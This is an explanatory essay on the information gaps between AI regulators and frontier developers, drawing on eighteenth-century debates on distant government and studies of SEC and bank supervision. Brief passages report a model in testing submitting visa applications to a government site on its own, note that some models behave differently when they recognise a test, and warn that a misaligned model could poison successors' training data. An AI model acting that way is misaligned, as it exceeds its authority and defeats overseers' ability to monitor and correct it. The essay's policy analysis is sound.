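# Information gaps between AI regulators and developers, and how to close them

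## What do AI developers know that regulators do not?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, analyse images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. Each company has information about its models that outsiders lack, such as what data went into them, what went wrong in testing, and which unreleased versions its own staff already use. The governments that oversee these companies rely on what the companies tell them and what emerges once the public can use a model. The information gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its systems and conduct and what its regulator knows. Economists call this information asymmetry, and regulators of banks and medicines have dealt with it for generations. The gap is unusually wide in AI because the products change from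 month to month and developers use some of their strongest models internally before any outsider has seen them.

### Where the companies are, and where the governments are

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pledge on AI safety at the White House (Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). The first five are the main American frontier developers, and Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, also listed frontier models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

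The United States produced 64.5% of notable new AI models in 2024 and China produced 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most governments therefore supervise a technology developed largely in other countries.

At least three American states have laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The table compares California and New York with four other governments that oversee, or try to oversee, the companies around San Francisco.

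| Seat of government | Distance from San Francisco | Who oversees developers | Their hold on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 120 km | California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Disclosure and incident reports under SB 53 |
| Albany | 4,100 km | DIGIT, a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services | Much the same under the RAISE Act, plus registration |
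| Washington | 3,900 km | CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department; the White House's Super Intelligence Force | Voluntary tests; a demand for incident reports |
| Brussels | 8,900 km | The European Commission's AI Office | Documentation and risk duties under the EU's AI Act |
| London | 8,600 km | The AI Security Institute | Tests of models that developers choose to share |
| Canberra | 12,200 km | Ministries and existing regulators | General Australian law |

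The federal center that tests AI models is poorly resourced for this work, even though Washington looks like the natural home for it. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its safety research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. Officials in Sacramento or Canberra cannot use findings that federal testers do not share. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

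The Super Intelligence Force is newer and more ambitious. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches and similar failures. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

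### Three kinds of distance

The table measures only geographical distance from developers. This distance matters because some knowledge comes only from being present, such as which procedures staff skip when a deadline looms, or whose warnings colleagues ignore. People seldom write such things down, and they are hard to convey in a report. On this measure, Sacramento should be the best informed of the six. Yet Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California, unlike New York, has no register of the developers its law covers. The New York office, 4,100 km away, will soon have its list.

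Legal distance means that a regulator lacks authority over a developer. Britain's institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees to share it, and that depends partly on Washington. In October 2026, Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, then reversed the request. Australia is in an even weaker position. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system may cause harm outside the country where it was built. If that happens in Australia, officials there may have access to the victims while the records that explain the event are in California.

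Legal distance does not depend only on borders. The September pledge had American leaders on both sides, yet it binds nobody because its signatories say that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls. New York's law, by contrast, applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, and headquarters location alone does not determine who must comply, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

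A regulator may work inside a developer's offices, with full rights to its documents, and still be unable to use them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of what outsiders lack when they need evidence from AI companies, lists seven sources of asymmetry, including data, design documents, operating logs, expertise, computing power and the in-house tools engineers use to analyse a model. An agency that received a complete copy of a model would still lack most of these. It also could not afford to rebuild the model to see why it turned out as it did. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and CAISSI's entire budget is less than a tenth of that.

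### What developers withhold, and why

Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how a model performed on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that much of this information never leaves the company. Leading developers also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Companies usually say little about how they acquire and process training data, though it shapes how a model behaves. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats, but an auditor cannot tell whether a developer did this without seeing the data.

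Bengio and colleagues accept that protecting intellectual property, staying ahead of competitors and keeping models secure are legitimate reasons for developers to withhold information. They add that silence can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the developers' worries in more detail. Rivals who hear about a new training run learn of a product long before its release. If they hear that a company has shifted computing power to internal research, they could feel pushed to do the same. A description of safeguards helps anyone trying to get round them, which might include a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend).

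Most of these good reasons for not publishing information don't justify withholding it from a regulator. Charnock and colleagues make roughly this distinction. They would give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties over secure channels. The remaining objection is that the information could leak. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that companies have reason to fear disclosure through transparency laws or security breaches, and that sharing information safely requires secure premises, expert staff and careful protocols, none of which a government can improvise. They also note that other high-risk industries have managed to share information safely.

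Even if nothing leaks, developers still have a motive to withhold information, because a regulator may dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues concede that no summary or redaction removes that risk, and it is hard to see why a regulator should want it removed.

Some things, however, are unknown to both developers and regulators, so disclosure cannot reveal them. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

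### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

A hidden fact is something about a system that the developer knows and the regulator does not, such as the contents of the training data, an internal test result or the existence of an unreleased model. Hidden conduct is what people inside the company do that the regulator does not see, such as how closely staff supervise AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) or how they respond to a warning. Economists similarly distinguish hidden information from hidden action. The distinction matters because a developer can reveal a fact in one honest document, but conduct is ongoing, and a document describes it only at the time of writing.

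Anthropic's Mythos model was for a time unknown to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues note that the company's staff used it widely during the later stages of its development and reported that it made them about four times as productive on average. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Otherwise, they would have seen very little sign of it.

One example of hidden conduct became public in October 2026. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model in testing had submitted a visa application through the department's public website in May, and 19 more in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that an official said no agency system was compromised. The department already had the applications, but officials did not know that a model had filled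 them in. Once they learned this, they still needed to know how closely anyone was watching the model in May, when staff first noticed what it had done, and what they changed before August. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic found out shortly before it reported or had known for months.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers routinely answer questions of this sort. Each company would state what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, how long its models run without human steering, and what it plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour. The answers would help, but a regulator would still need some way to check that they match what the company does.

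### Models that never leave the building

Regulators have the most trouble seeing both facts and conduct in internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems that stay within the developer, while Charnock and colleagues also include publicly available models that staff use for privileged work such as AI research.

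Internal models tend to run with fewer restraints than public ones. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read confidential code, write code and launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late 2025 that AI was generating about 90% of the company's code. Internal use also affects the public, because these models help build the ones released next. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing this work could insert exploitable flaws into software or poison its successors' training data.

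Once a model is on sale, regulators can learn about it from user complaints, academic testing, news stories and competitors' comparisons. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to share. New York's new testing centre at Binghamton University has a similar problem. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reported in November 2026 that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the RAISE Act does not change that for unreleased models.

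Kwon and Casper then argue that the usual order of regulation does not work for internal AI systems. Ordinarily, a regulator establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction before it compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. For an AI system, jurisdiction depends on how much computing power went into training, what the system can do, what the company uses it for and whether the company has deployed it. When the system is internal, only the developer has those facts. The regulator needs them to establish jurisdiction, but it cannot compel the developer to disclose them until it has done so.

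Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But officials can send a request only to a company they know about. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a system that does not comply, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a very capable system in-house for years, in breach of the bill, and regulators would not find out unless an employee spoke up or the system went on sale.

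In practice, this circularity is probably less of an obstacle to finding the companies than the argument suggests, because the leading developers are well known. According to The Paypers, New York has opened a portal on which developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. The state's heavier duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Outsiders can see revenue much more easily than computing operations. The circularity would still be a problem with a wealthy newcomer working in secret, but there may be few of those.

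There is a strong argument that regulators lack the information to find the systems. A register lists companies, but not which models they run internally or how capable those models are. The California and New York laws both require a risk review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so the developer decides when the duty begins. In Europe, the detailed report on a model is due when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for purely internal models, officials mostly receive a general description of the company's safety process.

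The information gap can also widen between assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, adding a little more training or a new tool. By March it may be substantially more capable. If the developer judged each change too small to matter, it has had nothing to disclose, and the regulator's information still dates from January.

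### Notice, understand, act

Regulatory responsiveness is how quickly and well a regulator notices a problem, understands it and acts on it. A regulator can fail at one step and not another. In the visa case, the State Department learned what had happened about five months after the first application, and only because Anthropic told it. Understanding the problem would have required Anthropic's own account of how it supervised the model. Action followed the next day, when the Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must report security incidents and repair the damage, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The force's statement named no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

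Remedies differ in which of these steps they improve. A duty to report incidents can bring the first step forward by months, but it doesn't help with the second. New York will require notice of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and staff at the state office that receives it must then be able to tell a trivial fault from a grave one. That office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, with more staff due to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Fines affect the third step. New York's run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is not much to a company with more than $500 million a year in revenue.

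## Why was distant government thought to be unaccountable?

Eighteenth-century critics of distant government usually objected to governments far from their own citizens. Parliament ruled American colonies from across an ocean, and in 1787 Americans began to argue over whether one Congress could rule thirteen states. Critics complained that faraway rulers did not know the places they ruled, came from a different class with different interests, and could not be observed by people at home. The first complaint applies directly to AI regulators. The third applies with the roles reversed, because a regulator trying to judge a developer's conduct is in much the same position as a Georgia farmer trying to judge a congressman's.

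### Montesquieu on small republics

Later writers quoted Montesquieu's version of the argument, from *Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He held that a republic needs a small territory to last. A large republic contains large fortunes, and a man with a large fortune soon finds that he can rise by oppressing his fellow citizens. In a large republic, the public good is "sacrificed to a thousand private views". In a small one, people see and understand the public interest better, and abuses have less room to spread.

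In *Beyond Publius*, Levy finds several arguments combined here. One concerns motive, since citizens care less about the common good as their fortunes and interests diverge. Another concerns information. Even a public-spirited citizen cannot take in everything that bears on the common good of a country with great ports and remote mountain villages, and he tends to mistake his own region's interest for everyone's. The information argument would hold even if everyone involved were honest.

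Levy also recovers an often forgotten argument about soldiers. Montesquieu wrote in an earlier book that the senate could observe its generals while Rome ruled only Italy. Once the legions had crossed the Alps and stayed abroad for years, the soldiers came to depend on their commanders, and Rome could no longer tell whether the man in charge of a provincial army was "its general or its enemy". The senate relied on letters from the general, who controlled the troops, knew the facts and had a reason to withhold them.

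Montesquieu thought a large state could avoid tyranny. Small republics could join in a confederation to defend themselves, as the Dutch and the Swiss had, while each still watched over its own affairs. Levy reads him as preferring the British solution, a monarchy with much of the spirit of a republic.

### The Anti-Federalists on a distant capital

After delegates in Philadelphia finished drafting the United States Constitution in September 1787, the states had to decide whether to ratify it. Its opponents, the Anti-Federalists, wrote in newspapers under pen names. Brutus, one of the ablest, was probably Robert Yates, a New York judge who had walked out of the Philadelphia convention. The identity of another, the Federal Farmer, is still uncertain.

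*Brutus, no. 1* (18 October 1787) quotes Montesquieu, then adds its own argument that a legislature for the whole continent could not have enough members to know the conditions and needs of every district. Even if it did, it would not have time to attend to them all, and an assembly that large could not get anything done. Better information would therefore not have answered Brutus's objection, because Congress would still have lacked the time to use it.

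In *Federal Farmer 2* (9 October 1787), Federal Farmer wanted a legislature with the same interests, feelings and opinions that the people would have if they all met together. He thought it impossible to assemble one from places "five, six, and seven hundred miles from the seat of government". He also thought citizens should have a court within about a day's travel, so that they could bring their witnesses and face a jury of neighbours. A single national supreme court, even one that moved around, would leave the average litigant 150 or 200 miles away. This is the most practical version of the argument against distant government, because evidence is easier to gather near an event and hard to move.

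Brutus wrote in *Brutus 3* (15 November 1787) that representatives "should resemble those who appoint them", closely enough that a foreigner could judge the people's character by knowing their representatives. The proposed House would have 65 members, six of them from New York. He did not believe that six men could resemble New York's farmers, merchants and mechanics, and he expected the seats to go to the rich and well connected. He also calculated that 25 men could pass a law, with a majority of 17 in a bare House quorum of 33 and eight votes in a thinly attended Senate.

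The Federal Farmer thought, in *Federal Farmer 7* (31 December 1787), that a man representing 30,000 or 40,000 people would get to know only "a few respectable characters" among them. However much a distant representative hears, it comes from people who can reach him. The Federal Farmer feared combinations of these few more than he feared a tyrant or a mob. A regulator that relies on the largest developers for its briefings runs the same risk. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, can begin this way even if no one takes a bribe.

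Absence could also change the representative. Brutus, in *Brutus No. 16*, warned that six years in the federal city, among the great and mighty, would "wean" a senator "from his constituents". He wanted senators to serve four years and then make way for others.

His most serious warning was about people's ability to watch their rulers. He argued that people trust rulers whom they know, who answer to them and whom they can remove. Across a continent, they would know few of their rulers and little of what those rulers did. Voters in Georgia and New Hampshire would not know one another's minds, so they could not combine to turn out a bad Congress. They would come to suspect every measure and stop supporting the laws, and the government would need an army to enforce them. The Federal Farmer also expected this, predicting that laws would work gently near the capital and by fear at the edges, and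 neither man's argument assumed that the rulers would start out wicked.

The Anti-Federalists wanted to keep the union. Federal Farmer argued in *An Additional Number of Letters to the Republican* (1788) that a free and mild government could cover a country as large as the United States only as a federal republic, in which the states kept most of their powers.

### Madison's two replies

In *The Federalist 10* (22 November 1787), James Madison, who had done as much as anyone to shape the Constitution, challenged the assumption that a small community governs itself well. He defined a faction as a group, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the lasting good of the community. He thought factions would always exist, mostly because some people own more than others. A minority faction can be outvoted, so the danger is a majority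 faction. A small society has fewer interests, so one of them is more likely to have a majority, and its members live close enough together to coordinate. A larger republic has more groups, and people with a common motive to oppress find it harder to discover one another and act together. Levy traces the idea to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who had already argued that a republic might be steadier in a large country than in a small one.

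This argument is a good reply to Montesquieu, and to Brutus's view that a republic's citizens should be alike. Where everyone shares an interest, nobody speaks for the people it harms. A town that depends on one employer is a clear modern example, and a regulator who lives there has neighbours who work for that employer.

Madison's argument is a much weaker answer to the Federal Farmer, who worried about a rich minority. Madison deals briefly with minority factions, saying the majority will vote them down, but it can do that only if it knows what they are up to. Nor does he deny that distance leaves representatives less informed. He concedes that a representative with too many electors will know too little about their local circumstances, while one with too few will be too attached to them to pursue national aims. He would leave national interests to Congress and local ones to the state legislatures.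 That division is in dispute again now that both states and Washington want a say over AI developers.

Three months later he took up the complaint about knowledge itself. Madison, in *The Federalist 56* (16 February 1788, an essay that Alexander Hamilton also claimed), argued that a representative needs to know only what bears on the powers he exercises. For Congress the relevant subjects were mainly commerce, taxation and the militia. A few members from each state could carry enough local knowledge of those, and much of it was already on paper in the states' own laws. "A skilful individual in his closet, with all the local codes before him", could draft some tax laws for the whole union without asking anybody anything. (A closet was a private study.)

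Both sides cited the British House of Commons, which had 558 members for about eight million people. Brutus calculated that this was one member for every 14,000 or so, more than twice the representation that Americans could ever have under the Constitution. Madison excluded the half of the Commons elected by just 5,723 voters and counted one genuine representative for every 28,670 people. He added that Britain had still kept much of its freedom and that few of its bad laws came from Parliament's ignorance of people's circumstances, though Americans who remembered the Stamp Act might have disputed that.

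Madison was right that the knowledge a government needs depends on the powers it has. An agency that only keeps a register of AI developers needs to know far less about them than one that can order them to stop using a model. But his reply assumed that federal powers would stay narrow, and *Brutus 1* had predicted that they would absorb those of the states. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published an argument that Brutus was right, citing the modern reach of Congress's power over commerce. That reach is a problem for Madison's reply whatever one's politics, because a Congress that makes law for hospitals and nuclear reactors needs more knowledge than his skilful individual could find in a study.

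### Hamilton on who keeps watch

In *The Federalist 84* (28 May 1788), Hamilton answered the complaint that people could not watch a distant government. He pointed out that only people on the spot can observe a legislature for themselves. The people of Montgomery County, which then covered the western two-thirds of New York, could not observe even their own state legislature. They depended on informed people they trusted, who in turn depended on newspapers, letters from representatives and the measures themselves. They would have the same sources on the national government, so Hamilton concluded that most arguments from distance rested on "a palpable illusion of the imagination".

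He thought state governments could set up a regular system for gathering news about federal officials, and would pass on anything damaging, "if it were only from the rivalship of power". Citizens near the capital would also raise the alarm, because they had the same interest in general liberty as everyone else. He expected people to be better informed about Congress than about their own state legislatures.

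This is the best of the three replies. Hamilton looks for people who can find out what the government is doing and have a motive to tell the public, rather than relying on the public to observe it directly. Events partly confirmed his view within ten years. In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the federal government, and prosecutors charged opposition newspaper editors. The legislatures of Virginia and Kentucky protested, much as he had predicted, although other states declined to join them, and in 1800 voters removed the party responsible from power. The prosecutions also showed that a government can target the people who inform the public.

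Hamilton's method also works only when the conduct in question leaves a public trace. Newspapers can report a vote in Congress, but they can report almost nothing about an AI developer's internal deployment. Even if citizens can follow Congress from a distance, Congress may still know little about them, so Hamilton did not answer Brutus's objection that a legislature would lack the time to attend to every district. Hamilton did object that the argument from remoteness, if it proved anything, proved that there should be no general government at all. The Federal Farmer's answer was to give the general government fewer powers.

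### Burke on the Atlantic

In *The speech of Edmund Burke, Esq; on moving his resolutions for conciliation* (22 March 1775), Burke, an Irish-born member of the House of Commons, listed six causes of the American colonists' resistance, ending with their distance from Britain. "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution", he told the House, and a single point left unexplained could defeat a whole policy. He thought every large empire faced this limit. His example was the Ottoman sultan, who could not govern Egypt as he governed Thrace, so he accepted what obedience he could get and kept his provinces by governing them loosely.

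Burke's best evidence was a failed prediction. Britain had abolished the old government of Massachusetts, believing that the mere prospect of anarchy would make the colony submit. The province then managed tolerably well for nearly a year without a governor, a council or judges. Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, reported that people there obeyed the colonists' improvised government far better than they had ever obeyed the old one. His letter had reached London and was among the papers before the House when Burke spoke. Ministers had no sense of how colonists would react, and by the time they found out, the policy was almost a year old. Fighting began at Lexington four weeks after the speech, and the news took nearly six weeks to reach London.

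Some defenders of British policy denied that distance mattered, because under the theory of virtual representation Parliament represented the colonists anyway. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official who helped draft the Stamp Act, argued in 1765 that Americans were in the same position as the great majority of people in Britain, who had no vote but whose interests Parliament looked after. Burke accepted the theory within limits. In his *Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792), which argued for giving Irish Catholics the vote, he wrote that virtual representation depends on real sympathy and a common interest between representatives and the people they act for. He thought it could even work better than elections, since voters make mistakes, but would not last unless those people also had some actual votes. In the 1775 speech, he had asked how virtual representation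 could cross the Atlantic to America when Parliament had found it insufficient for Wales.

Most of the world now has, at best, virtual representation in decisions about AI. Australians cannot vote for officials in California or Washington, so they have to hope those officials share their interest in safe models. By Burke's test, that hope is reasonable for disasters that would affect everyone, but much less so for harms that fall mainly outside the United States.

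### The East India Company

Burke's other great subject was the East India Company, a private trading firm with its head office in London. It had its own army and, from 1765, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which had more people than Britain. A letter from Calcutta took around six months to reach London, so a question and its answer could easily take a year. The directors knew too little about their own employees in India. Parliament, though only a couple of miles from the head office, knew mostly what the directors chose to pass on.

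The reports that did arrive could mislead. Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who took charge there in 1772, told the Company's directors that year that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, a figure that historians now dispute. He also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because its collectors had kept the total up by force. Anyone in London who judged the province by its revenue accounts would have thought 1771 was a good year.

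By then the Company was short of cash and had asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act gave the directors 14 days after receiving letters from India to send copies of anything about revenue to the Treasury, and of anything about civil or military affairs to a secretary of state. It also placed Bengal under a governor-general and a council of four, and named all five men, with Hastings as governor-general. Three of the councillors came out from England. The Crown appointed the judges of a new Supreme Court in Calcutta.

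The new councillors landed in October 1774, more than a year after the Act had passed, and quarrelled with Hastings almost at once. The three from England outvoted him until one of them died in 1776. They took up a bribery accusation that an Indian official named Nandakumar had made against Hastings. The Supreme Court then tried Nandakumar for an old forgery and had him hanged, and historians still argue over whether Hastings was involved. Philip Francis, one of the three, wrote home to ministers with his own version of events. London therefore had two accounts of nearly everything, from rivals who watched each other closely, and no good way to tell which to believe.

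Having the letters did not give ministers the power to act on them either. Lucy Sutherland's *The East India Company in Eighteenth-Century Politics* (1952) showed how far the government after 1773 relied on cultivating directors and shareholders who would vote its way. This could fail on important decisions. In May 1782 the House of Commons resolved that the Company should recall Hastings. The directors eventually agreed, but the shareholders overruled them, and he stayed until 1785.

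Burke wanted Parliament to take control of the East India Company. In his 1783 speech on Charles James Fox's East India Bill, reprinted in *Miscellaneous Writings* (1999), he complained that very young Englishmen ruled Bengal without mixing with its people or feeling for them, and went home as soon as they had made their fortunes. He thought they had learned almost nothing about the Bengalis, despite living thousands of miles closer to them than he did. The House of Lords rejected the bill.

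William Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control of six privy councillors, including the Chancellor of the Exchequer and a secretary of state. The Board could read the Company's papers on government and revenue. The directors had to submit their draft dispatches on these subjects to the Board, which could rewrite them, and then had to send the rewritten text to India. On secret matters the Board could send orders through a committee of at most three directors, who kept them from their colleagues. The Crown could now recall a governor-general without the shareholders' consent. The directors kept control of commerce and of most appointments.

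Historians give this Act more credit than the earlier one. C. H. Philips, in *The East India Company, 1784–1834* (1940), traced how Henry Dundas made the Board dominant on political questions. H. V. Bowen, in *The Business of Empire* (2006), described how the Company's head office learned to run an empire by exchanging vast numbers of documents. Officials in Bengal also behaved better, though much of the credit belongs to Lord Cornwallis, who arrived as governor-general in 1786, barred revenue officials from private trade and paid them enough to live without it.

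A governor-general could still act before the Board could stop him. The Act of 1784 forbade him to start a war without authority from London unless an enemy was about to attack. Richard Wellesley, who held the post from 1798 to 1805, annexed about half of the kingdom of Awadh and went to war with the Marathas, then the strongest power in India. His superiors learned of the fighting months after it had begun. They eventually replaced him, but the Company kept most of the territory. The Act had done a good deal to help the Board notice problems in India and something to help it understand them, but the Board still struggled to act in time because news and orders travelled by ship.

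The philosopher John Stuart Mill worked at the East India Company's head office for 35 years and drafted many of its dispatches, though he had never been to India. In 1852 he told a committee of the House of Lords that the government of India was carried on entirely in writing, so the authorities at home had a record of every act and the reasons for it. Five years later much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied and revolt spread across northern India. London had received no useful warning from the files, and most of the British officers who lived alongside the soldiers had not expected it either.

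### Hayek and Scott on what reports leave out

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, gave a general reason why a complete set of files can leave so much out. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central economic planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered pieces, held by people who know about a particular place at a particular moment. One of his examples was the shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A statistical office cannot collect what the shipper knows, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the shipper earns money from those differences. The figures would also reach the central planners too late to be useful.

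Hayek therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide, using prices to learn what they needed to know about the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know why.

Regulators can accept Hayek's claim that central authorities lack local knowledge more easily than his solution of leaving decisions to the people on the spot. In AI, those people are the developer's own staff, and they can't learn from prices how much harm a dangerous model would do to everyone else. Hayek's shipper, by contrast, bears the losses from his own mistakes. The Roman general beyond the Alps and the tax collector in Bengal also had local knowledge, and they used it for their own benefit.

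James Scott, an American political scientist, made a related argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), and he did not trust large markets to do much better. He argued that officials can govern only what they can measure and record, so they simplify it to fit their records and then often change the world to match. From the late eighteenth century, German foresters recorded forests only as quantities of timber. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species in rows, which made the trees easy to count. The first crop grew well, but later ones sickened because the old forest's mixture of plants, insects and fungi, which the foresters' records left out, had kept the soil fertile.

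Scott used the Greek word *metis* for practical skill that people gain by doing something for years in one place. A captain who can cross an ocean still hands his ship to a local pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows the currents and sandbanks there. Scott also described how Paris taxi drivers protest by obeying every rule in the traffic code, which brings the city to a halt. Traffic normally moves because drivers know when to depart from the rules, which they can't learn from reading the code. For the same reason, a developer's written safety procedures are incomplete evidence of how its staff work.

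A regulator in Albany or Canberra can learn hidden facts fairly well from written reports, such as the date of a security breach or the size of a training run, and Madison's man in his study could make use of them. Hidden conduct, such as whether engineers read the alerts that their monitoring system sends them, is harder to learn about this way. Moving the regulator closer might help with that, and researchers have tried to measure whether it does. But being nearby may not be enough without experience of the work. Scott's pilot knows the harbour because he has worked in it for years, whereas Burke's young men lived in Bengal without learning much about it.

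## Do regulators farther from a firm supervise it worse?

Economists usually approach this question through a model of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968. In this model, a firm complies with a rule if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of detection, is larger than what the firm would gain.

Suppose a firm could save $2 million by skipping a safety test, and the penalty for skipping it is $10 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty equals the $2 million saved, so the chance must be above 20% before the firm will run the test.

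Distance can push the chance of detection below 20%. If a regulator oversees 100 of these firms, has 150 inspector-days a year, and needs three days per visit, it can inspect half of them. If inspectors spot a skipped test half the time, each firm faces a 25% chance of detection and complies. If the regulator then moves and every visit takes two extra days of travel, it can inspect only 30 firms. The chance of detection falls to 15%, the expected penalty falls to $1.5 million, and all 100 firms would do better to skip the test.

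The regulator could make up for the distance by raising the penalty above $13.3 million. New York's maximum fine for a developer's first violation is $1 million, which would not deter this firm even if detection were certain, though a real developer would also worry about its reputation.

### Company accounts and the SEC's offices

Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, tested whether distance matters for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the accounts of American public companies. The SEC then had its headquarters in Washington and five regional offices. They identified 331 companies that had restated their profits downwards between January 1997 and June 2002 because of accounting irregularities, and compared each of 985 counties' share of these companies with its share of all public companies. Counties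 within 100 km of an SEC office had fewer restating companies than their share of all public companies would predict.

They put the difference at three and a half times, which looks like an arithmetic mistake. They estimated that counties near an office had about 0.1 fewer restating companies, then compared this with 0.028, the share of companies in the sample that restated. The average county had about 0.34 restating companies (331 divided by 985), so 0.1 fewer is a reduction of about 30%, which is still large.

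There are reasons to think the difference is real. Restatements that raised profits, which are more likely to be honest mistakes, had no relation to distance. The data also omit companies that cheated and never got caught. If these are more common far from the SEC, the true difference is larger than 30%. But companies can choose their locations. *Catch Me If You Can* (Calluzzo, Wang and Wu, 2015) found that companies with signs of misreporting were more likely to move their headquarters, and that possible fraudsters tended to move to places where the regional SEC office was less strict with local firms. Some of the 30% may therefore come from dishonest companies choosing to locate far from the SEC.

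Kedia and Rajgopal also found that the SEC was more likely to take action against companies near its offices, partly because travel used up scarce time and money. But among counties with restatements, being close raised the likelihood of enforcement by only 3.8% of its average, which seems too little to explain the whole gap in misreporting. Companies' beliefs may matter more, because a firm can only act on its own guess about the chance of being caught. Managers near an SEC office can learn how its staff think, for example by hiring accountants and lawyers who used to work there. Consistent with this, counties with more than two earlier enforcement cases had fewer restatements, while one or two cases made no detectable difference. But Kedia and Rajgopal could not rule out that the SEC had already caught the worst offenders in those counties.

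### What banks did after their supervisors moved away

Studies of banks can follow the same firms before and after their supervisor moves, which controls for many differences between places. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's nationally chartered banks from Washington through more than 60 field offices. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017) studied what happened when the OCC closed some of these offices. They dated the closures using the agency's old internal telephone directories, as they explained in a 2017 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?*

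A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After a regulator's office closed, the ratio of capital to assets at the banks it had supervised fell by 3.7% compared with other banks in the same metropolitan area, equivalent to a drop from 10% to about 9.6%. The banks lowered the ratio deliberately by raising dividends about 10% more than the others did, and they were more likely to fail two to three years later. When an office opened nearby, banks did the reverse.

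The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one next to it was losing work, so trouble at the affected banks probably did not cause the closures. Nearby state-chartered banks, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no change. The effect was stronger where a closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor.

These banks filed their capital ratios in regular reports that headquarters could read throughout. Local examiners could also judge whether the reported capital was enough for the loans the bank had made, and they could demand more than the legal minimum. Gopalan and colleagues found that the effect persisted throughout their sample, which ended in the mid-2010s, even though information technology had improved enormously, so sending the numbers to Washington faster did not replace local examiners.

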